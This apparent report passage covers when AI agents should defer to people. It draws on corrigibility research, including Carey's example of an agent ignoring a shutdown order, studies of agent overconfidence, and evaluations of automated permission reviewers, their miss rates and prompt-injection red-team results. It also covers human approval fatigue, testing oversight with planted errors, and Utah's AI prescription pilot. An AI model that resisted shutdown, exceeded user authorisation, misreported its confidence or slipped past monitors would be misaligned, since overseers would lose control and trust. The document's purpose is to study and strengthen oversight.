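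Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the agent obeys every order and checks whether it would have done the same by following its model. If the model fits poorly, the agent keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this approach did better than inference without the check when the model was missing features, and equally well when it wasn't.

### When the agent is wrongly confident

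The traveller's agent could also be overconfident. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that she wants earlier flights, but she wants them only 60 per cent of the time, and she answers questions wrongly 5 per cent of the time. By the agent's estimate, acting is worth $98 and asking $94, so it rebooks without asking. In reality, acting is worth $20 and asking $55. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but it greatly overestimates the chance that she wants earlier flights.

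*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can have the same effect. In Carey's example, the agent's model of what the person values has a 10 per cent chance of containing a plus sign where a minus sign should be. In half of those cases, the error makes a disastrous action look attractive, and the agent ignores an order to shut down. This creates a 5 per cent chance of losing 50 points, an average loss of 2.5. Since the most anyone can win is 2, the average score is negative whatever the person orders.

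If the agent instead has to shut down on command, whatever it calculates, the person can order a safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 points on average. But the problem returns if the agent can find a course of action in which the shutdown command isn't available. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify thoroughly and that the agent has no incentive to avoid. The shop's payment limit works on the same principle. It rejects a $4,000 refund even if the agent is certain the customer is owed the money.

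Carey also found a flaw in the trial period. If the agent records a good action and a bad one as the same action because it can't tell them apart, its predictions of the person's orders will look perfect, so it will pass the trial and then take the bad action every time.

Another response is to stop basing deference on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent five values ranked in strict priority, with deference to people at the top and success at its task at the bottom. No amount of task success could then make up for a failure to defer. The paper proves a limit on the chance of a violation, even if the agent has learned each value slightly wrong.

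### When the agent knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side a different piece of the information. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether its code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

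| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Legacy code has a payoff of +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code has a payoff of −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. If the agent always asks, the user can't tell which kind of code she is approving. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and accepts on version 2.0, where it is +2. Counting a refusal as 0, the average over all four cases is 1. The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking, since the worst result is only −1, and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any request is for modern code and accepts only on version 2.0, which raises the average to 1.75.

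Asking a more informative question would work even better than asking less. If the agent could tell the user which code it has, she would approve exactly the two combinations that work, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can safely leave the decision to the person when it can pass on everything it has observed. They also find that partial communication sometimes makes the best agent defer less, so adding a little more detail to a prompt may not help. At the shop, the employee could judge "Approve refund of $640?" much better if the prompt also included the delivery date, the customer's message and the part of the policy that the agent relied on.

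### Where q and L come from

The shop can use its ratings of each action for L and the error rate from its trials as a first estimate of q. But an average across all refunds hides the most important differences among them.

Suppose 95 per cent of requests are routine and the agent gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, while the other 5 per cent involve disputed deliveries and it gets about 18 per cent of those wrong. The overall error rate is still 1 per cent. For a $1,000 refund at that average rate, a prompt to the weak reviewer saved less than it cost. For a disputed $1,000 refund, the same prompt saves about $24. The shop can therefore save much more with the same reviewer if it can identify the disputed cases.

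Sometimes a simple rule, such as a flag from the courier, identifies the refunds the agent should ask about. For the rest, the shop would like the agent to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. To do this, the agent must be well calibrated, so that it succeeds, for example, on about 80 per cent of the tasks where it states 80 per cent confidence. It must also discriminate, which means stating higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that gave every refund a 99 per cent chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated if 1 per cent were wrong, but its confidence would not help it choose which refunds to ask about.

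### Whether to trust the agent's own confidence

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent finished each task, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- |
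| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

For GPT-5.2 Codex, this means estimating q at 27 per cent when it was actually 65 per cent. If a shop used such estimates in the rule, its agent would ask far too rarely.

If an agent is overconfident by a consistent amount, its owner can use its record to correct its estimates. It is harder to fix estimates that don't distinguish successes from failures. Given one successful and one failed task, the reviewing agents would have given the success the higher estimate only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better, at 53 to 64 per cent, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer, though the samples were too small to be sure. Estimates made partway through didn't solve the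 problem either. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence usually fell as it worked, but it fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced its overconfidence. It also seemed to help Claude and Gemini tell good solutions from bad ones. But it lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad solutions almost equally, so Kaddour and colleagues could get better calibration with a simple statistical correction. Looking for bugs raised the cost of each review from 23 to 52 cents, which is still cheap compared with a $2 question to a person.

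*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models make sensible decisions given their own estimates of q. Each model was offered a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half. Every model was overconfident, but its choices were roughly rational given its estimates, so the poor decisions came mainly from bad estimates. Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although it barely improved at telling which ones it could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned almost nothing.

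Telling an agent to "ask if unsure" is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent is rarely unsure. Access to tools may make this worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents often trust a tool's output blindly, or overestimate their abilities simply because they have tools. For example, a refund agent that can look up deliveries might be very confident that a parcel arrived when the courier has wrongly marked it as delivered.

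The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and their successors may judge themselves better. Training can also help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at each step of simulated household tasks. Training scored each statement against the outcome of the whole task, typically with this formula:

score = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

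An agent that states 90 per cent confidence scores 0.99 if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. It gets the best average score by stating its true chance of success. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model did no worse at the tasks.

The trained model's confidence at its first step indicated which tasks it was likely to fail. Its confidence was much less useful for telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. If larger models learn the same way, their confidence could help the shop decide which requests to send to an employee from the start, but it would be less reliable for detecting that the agent has gone wrong halfway through. Hathidara's results come from one small family of models in simulated settings, so the shop would still have to check the agent's confidence against its own refunds.

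Even a well-trained agent's confidence estimate is useful only if the agent reports it honestly. A fraudster who can plant instructions in an email can also tell the agent to report 99 per cent confidence. The shop should have the agent ask when its estimate is low, and whenever a fixed rule requires a question, however high the estimate is.

### What the rule leaves out

**Other people's losses** are easy to omit. Horvitz defined the value of an action as its value to the user, which was reasonable for a calendar assistant. Suppose that wrongly closing a private customer's account costs the shop $10 in staff time and the customer $400 in lost store credit. With q at 1 per cent, a perfect reviewer saves the shop 10 cents on average, less than the $2 cost of a prompt, so a shop that counts only its own losses would never ask. If it chooses to count the customer's losses too, the reviewer saves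 $4.10 and the prompt is worthwhile.

Consent matters even when the agent is right. Suppose a personal assistant correctly predicts that its user would agree to send her medical history to an insurer. Because q is close to zero, under the rule it would send the file without asking. But the decision belongs to her, and sending the file without permission wrongs her even if she would have said yes. The off-switch game also leaves this out, since it treats her answer only as information about what she wants. Agents should always be required to ask before taking actions of this kind, although the user could give permission in advance for a whole class of them.

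An organisation may also want **accountability**, meaning a named person who can explain a decision and answer for it. This can justify asking for approval even when the approver catches few errors, but only if the approver has the time, information and authority to refuse. An employee who has to approve a refund every ten seconds has too little control to be fairly held responsible. The shop would do better to hold the manager who set the limits responsible.

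Finally, some **losses are too large to judge by their average**. Suppose each of the shop's 18,000 refund requests a year carries a one-in-a-million chance that the agent empties the company's bank account, a $50 million loss that would end the business. The average loss is $50 per request, which looks like an ordinary cost. But the chance of ruin within ten years is about 16 per cent, and the weak reviewer would lower it only to about 14 per cent. Earlier savings can't make up for bankruptcy. The owners also couldn't verify the one-in-a-million figure without about three million trials without a failure, so they should limit the agent to a separate account that holds only a few days' refunds.

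## Choosing a form of oversight and testing whether it works

The value of an approval prompt depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which depends on how the shop organises the review. An employee could approve each refund, approve a plan that covers many refunds, watch the agent live, or check a sample of its decisions afterwards. The shop could also use an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.

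### What each form can catch

The table applies these options to the shop's 18,000 refund requests a year, assuming the agent gets 180 wrong and a person takes two minutes to check each request. The figure for the automated reviewer is based on one that misses 17 per cent of wrong refunds and blocks 0.4 per cent of correct ones. Anthropic measured those rates on programming work, so they are only a rough guide for refunds.

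| Form of oversight | What it can catch | When it takes effect | Staff time per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each refund | Any single error that the prompt makes visible | Before the refund | 600 hours |
| Approval of a plan | A misunderstanding that would affect a whole group of refunds | Before the first refund in the group | A few minutes per plan |
| Live monitoring | Runs of strange or repeated refunds | During the run | 2,920 hours, at eight hours a day |
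| Automated review | Refunds that break a rule or exceed the request | Before the refund | About 7 hours, to check what it blocks |
| Later audit of a 5% sample | Patterns, and errors that only show up later | After the decision | 30 hours |

People who work with agents tend to combine several forms of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed the results.

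In theory, approving each action gives a person the most control, but they need to be able to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that people know where to focus their attention.

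Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens. If the refund agent proposes to compensate everyone affected by a postal strike, an employee can notice that it is counting from the wrong date before any refunds go out. But the agent may depart from the plan, so someone should also check the result. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), users of the programming agent Devin approve the plan first and review the finished code separately.

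Live monitoring would take more of the shop's time than approving every refund. The agent handles about 49 requests a day, so someone watching for eight hours would see one roughly every ten minutes and would probably stop paying attention. Monitoring is better suited to fast or continuous work, especially if software checks for warning signs and alerts a person.

An audit happens after the agent has acted, but the shop's payments don't go out until the next morning, so an employee who checks that evening can still cancel them. The sample would contain about nine of the year's 180 wrong refunds, which is enough to reveal a common fault but probably not a rare one.

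It makes sense to choose a form of oversight for each class of action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logs and later checks for low-risk browsing, and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions such as transfers and deletions. The time people spend on oversight can also improve results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems that performed better with people involved than when fully autonomous, and notes that people contribute context and preferences that the agent lacks.

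### People and an automated reviewer on the same commands

In a coding study published in August 2026, Anthropic compared human approval of each action with automated review. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

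The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
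| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked and 5 per cent of those it allowed. A second check adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the first.

The testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rejection rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts, would produce this pattern. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because the testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

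Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people click through prompts. Users approved 93 per cent of single-action prompts in the figures it published in March, and 97 per cent in August. A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. It is more suggestive that users reject 39 per cent of plans, and that many people avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. Without an automated reviewer, those users would realistically have no reviewer at all.

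### What the automated reviewer misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published tests of an earlier version of the reviewer. It works in two stages. The first decides quickly and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
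| Overreaching actions missed, from 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 simulated ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. At these rates, the first stage alone would stop about nine of the ten but also block some 850 harmless actions. Adding the second stage would reduce the number of harmless actions blocked to about 40, but let through roughly one more harmful action. Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on what that extra action could do.

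The 17 per cent miss rate comes from nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Overreach that people missed may also be harder for the reviewer to spot.

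In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

Vague instructions make this weakness worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate far above 17 per cent. They chose difficult tasks, so their result is a poor estimate of everyday performance, but people do often give agents vague instructions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested automated reviewers on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches,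 each with a definite set of permitted targets. It found that the reviewers do better with an explicit statement of what the user has authorised. For the refund agent, that statement could give the customer's order number and the largest refund the policy allows.

### Real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review.

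Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 out of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 out of 100,000 automated ones, there would be 63 cases of serious harm in the manual sessions and 72 in the automated ones, even though the automated percentage is lower. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates needed to tell which mode had more serious harm per session.

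Two outside companies tested the reviewer against attackers. One of them, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the share of all Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

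Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three of Anthropic's models with automated review on. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time without it. The results for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, are more informative. Attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19 per cent of the time when it had full access and 5.8 per cent with OpenAI's automated reviewer. This suggests that a reviewer can stop about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, although OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

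### How much weight Anthropic's results can bear

Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all of this work except Ji and colleagues' test and the study of explicit authorisation. It also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since customers on its business plans who adopted automated review completed about 25 per cent more code changes. The figures may still be right, and the company did publish the unflattering 17 per cent. But the choice of test matters a great deal, because "clearly dangerous" commands are probably the easiest kind for a reviewer built around a list of forbidden actions. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 trials measure the testers well but the reviewer much less well.

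The testers also had no stake in the code, and someone whose own database was at risk would presumably read more carefully. But even if owners caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would stop about 41 per cent, less than half the reviewer's rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that routine clicking is a poor safeguard, but it did not test an expert who reviews five important changes a week and has time to study each one. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes, and wrote in March that for someone who carefully checks every action, automated review is "arguably a regression".

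The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval doesn't work, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of its resistance to attack. He looked for ways to keep harmful tools and sensitive data away from agents, which is sensible whichever reviewer turns out to be better. Automated review has spread, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

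### Evidence from outside Anthropic

People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

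| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Prompts | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, which refers doubtful actions to the user | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User's own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People probably did better here than in Anthropic's experiment because the prompts used plain language, the session was short and more than a third of the actions were suspect. Overreach that frequent would keep people alert, but people using real agents have far less reason to expect trouble.

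The automated reviewer in Yan's study referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, and users approved 46 per cent of them. The weak point was therefore the user's decision. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since most people were happy for the agent to ring the airport and confirm a flight. But many approved reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Standing rules did worst because people set most of them to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

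Reviews of finished work have similar problems. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Better code could explain some of this, and the study did not measure code quality directly. However, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like habit than a considered rise in trust. Over the same months, approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell.

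A reviewer's confidence doesn't show that the review worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with an agent that sometimes left a hidden defect. The visible tests still passed, and the programmers were told in the instructions that passing them didn't guarantee correct code. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

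The programmers caught half the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples were small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the effect is real, a visible failure makes people careful only briefly, so a company can't rely on last month's incident to keep its employees alert.

### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what the machine is doing, yet still has to step in when it fails, which is likely to be in the hardest cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to AI agents and that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, an overseer needs knowledge of the work, sustained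 attention and a good picture of what the agent is doing, and relying on agents weakens all three.

Human oversight can weaken in several ways. Approval fatigue grows with the number of prompts. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can be as strong at the first prompt as at the hundredth, which may help explain why Anthropic's testers did badly from the start. Reviewers can also lose skill, but this takes longer. Developers in one set of interviews assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Someone who no longer writes code may not know which of those assumptions to doubt.

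Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then have even less reason to look closely.

Some of the cited research strongly supports parts of this argument. In Endsley and Kiris (1995), people made navigation decisions with an automated adviser. When the adviser failed, those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well than those who had stayed more involved. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people in a flight simulation missed many failures of an automated engine monitor, but caught significantly more after doing the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. This suggests that a short period of manual monitoring can restore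 lost attention.

Evidence that people lose skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a chatbot, but this does not show that they would be worse at supervising an agent.

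None of these experiments followed people overseeing AI agents for months, so the full argument is plausible but not established. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how often programmers delegated work to agents and how well they found defects, though 36 people are too few to rule one out. However, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects while beginners fixed 17 per cent, which supports the claim that losing programming skill would be harmful.

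Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent requests permission to act, often in the middle of a plan that is hard to follow. People may still improve with experience if they are told how well they are doing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, though some of the improvement could have come from practice.

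### Remedies for the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to how organisations use it. The software could ask reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't anchor theirs. At the shop, an employee would read the customer's message, enter the refund they think is due, and only then see the agent's figure. This would take longer, so it makes more sense for a $900 refund than for a $20 one. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that measures of this kind reduced overreliance on AI, but people tended to like them less.

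Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure a reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the agent's work. For example, if the shop pays its employee by the number of refunds processed, every refusal costs the employee money. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, and rechecking the work of anyone with a long run of approvals.

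### Whether automated review solves the problem

An automated reviewer removes approval fatigue from most decisions, and Anthropic's flat block rate suggests that the reviewer doesn't develop a comparable weakness over a session. It may also make the remaining human decisions easier, because someone who looks only at blocked actions sees a higher share of harmful ones and has much more reason to pay attention. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, one in 1,000 was harmful overall, compared with about one in six of the blocked actions.

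Claude Code's users don't see every block, however. The agent usually looks for a safer route by itself, and the program returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By then, the user may have been away for hours and has to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly. Bainbridge's irony applies here too, since users are interrupted less often but also get less practice between interruptions. Yan's participants approved almost half of the overreach that the automated reviewer referred to them, even though they had been following the agent all along.

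Someone also has to oversee the automated reviewer. If the agent and its reviewer come from similar models, they may misread an instruction in the same way, and the reviewer's approval then adds little. An independent rule, such as the shop's payment limit, doesn't have this weakness.

The shop also can't assume that a reviewer will stay as good as it was when first tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

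Automated review therefore addresses Mitchell and colleagues' point about fatigue well, but it does nothing to preserve people's skills and may erode them faster. The best arrangement for the shop is probably to have an automated reviewer check ordinary refunds and an employee check the few large ones. That employee would also handle some requests from scratch each week. The shop would need to test this arrangement to know whether it works.

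### How to test an oversight arrangement

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of dangerous objects into X-ray scans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing the same with agents by planting known errors in their output and recording whether the overseer catches them. The shop could test an employee who approves refunds like this:

1. **Set the limits first.** The manager writes down the lowest acceptable catch rate, the highest acceptable false block rate, and what will replace the arrangement if it fails.
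2. **Prepare harmless test cases.** Someone who doesn't review refunds writes 60 wrong ones, based on mistakes from the agent's trials, and 60 that are correct but unusual. The payment system recognises all of them and never pays them.
3. **Spread them thinly.** The employee sees one of each kind a day among about 50 real refunds, at varying times in the shift.
4. **Record the results.** For each case, the shop notes the decision, how long it took and how many prompts came before it.
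5. **Apply the limits.** After 60 working days, the manager compares the results with what was written down.

The unusual but correct refunds are necessary because an employee who rejected everything would catch every error. Planting errors more often would finish the test sooner, but it would also keep the employee unusually alert and make the oversight look more effective than it is.

The lowest acceptable catch rate can come from the rule for when an agent should ask, which gave a minimum of 20 per cent for a $1,000 refund. Suppose the shop wants a comfortable margin and chooses 50 per cent. With only 60 cases, a reviewer can score well by luck, so the shop should set the pass mark at 37 rather than 30. A reviewer whose true rate was 50 per cent would then pass less than 5 per cent of the time, while one whose true rate was 70 per cent would pass about 94 per cent of the time.

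Sixty cases are too few to measure fatigue precisely. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent, the shop would need about 100 wrong refunds early in the shift and another 100 late in it. It could collect these sooner by combining several employees' results. If the catch rate does fall sharply, shorter shifts may be enough to fix it.

Other forms of oversight need different tests:

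- **Plan approval.** The shop inserts a step that its policy forbids and sees whether the employee objects.
- **Live monitoring.** It simulates a run of identical refunds and times how long it takes someone to stop them, including the payments already in the queue.
- **Later audit.** The catch rate is the share of refunds in the sample multiplied by the share of errors the auditor recognises. A perfect auditor with a 5 per cent sample finds only 5 per cent of planted errors.
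- **Automated review.** It can work through thousands of varied cases in a copy of the system. The shop should repeat the test whenever the agent or the reviewer changes.

Planted errors also pose risks to the people being tested. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting them is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the results to judge performance, and that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. Employees might learn to spot test cases instead of wrong refunds. The shop should tell employees that it runs such tests, promptly explain any test cases they missed, and keep individual scores out of pay decisions.

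The manager also has to accept the result. If the employee catches only 33 of the 60 errors, which is below the pass mark, the shop should switch to the replacement it named before the test began, even if 33 is more than half and no customer has complained.

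## Widening and narrowing autonomy as evidence comes in

A manager can plan changes to an agent's autonomy in advance, just as they can plan what would replace a failed oversight arrangement. Under staged autonomy, an agent starts with close review of everything it does and gets more freedom only when it meets conditions written beforehand. Other conditions, also written in advance, determine when it loses that freedom.

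Writing the conditions down first makes them harder to bend, and it also affects how much a pass shows about the agent's reliability. Suppose the shop will let the refund agent pay refunds without approval once it has handled a batch of 150 requests without a mistake. An agent that gets 2 per cent of requests wrong has about a 5 per cent chance of passing on a single batch. If the manager keeps running new batches until the agent passes, the same agent has about a 39 per cent chance of passing within ten batches. The manager should therefore fix the number of batches beforehand, or count the mistakes in all of them.

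### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying this approach in medicine with a pilot, launched in January 2026, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about renewals.

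A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent version of the prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system recommends one. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a doctor.

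The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company also excluded all injectable drugs.

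That leaves about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Some, such as vitamin D, carry much less risk than others, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
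| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

Two published accounts differ from the agreement on the first row. Medical Economics (2026) and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement counts 250 patients across the whole list. The list has at least nine classes, so if the count were by class, doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10 per cent sample, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review every decision in that phase. These are the rules the parties signed, though the state can amend the plan in writing.

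### The waiver and who pays for mistakes

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise prescription renewals. Its licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for using AI to authorise them, or against doctors who rely on the system and are named as the prescriber, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules. The waiver doesn't cover federal law, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

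Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic must have adequate financial resources and cover claims against the state offices involved, but the agreement does not specifically require malpractice insurance. An injured patient's compensation could therefore depend on how much the company can pay, or on any insurance it has chosen to buy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in JAMA Health Forum, reported that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, later listed changes to those terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot.

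### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one, so under the agreement it should have covered no more than 250 patients, though some of them renewed more than one prescription.

Press reports give the doctors' agreement with the recommended renewals as either 91 or 97 per cent. Both figures are right. Suppose there were 250 cases:

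- The system recommends renewal in 180 and escalates 70.
- The first doctor accepts 164 of the 180, which is 91 per cent, and wants more information about the other 16.
- A second doctor looks at those 16 and would accept about 11 of them.
- At least one doctor has now accepted 175 of the 180, or 97 per cent.

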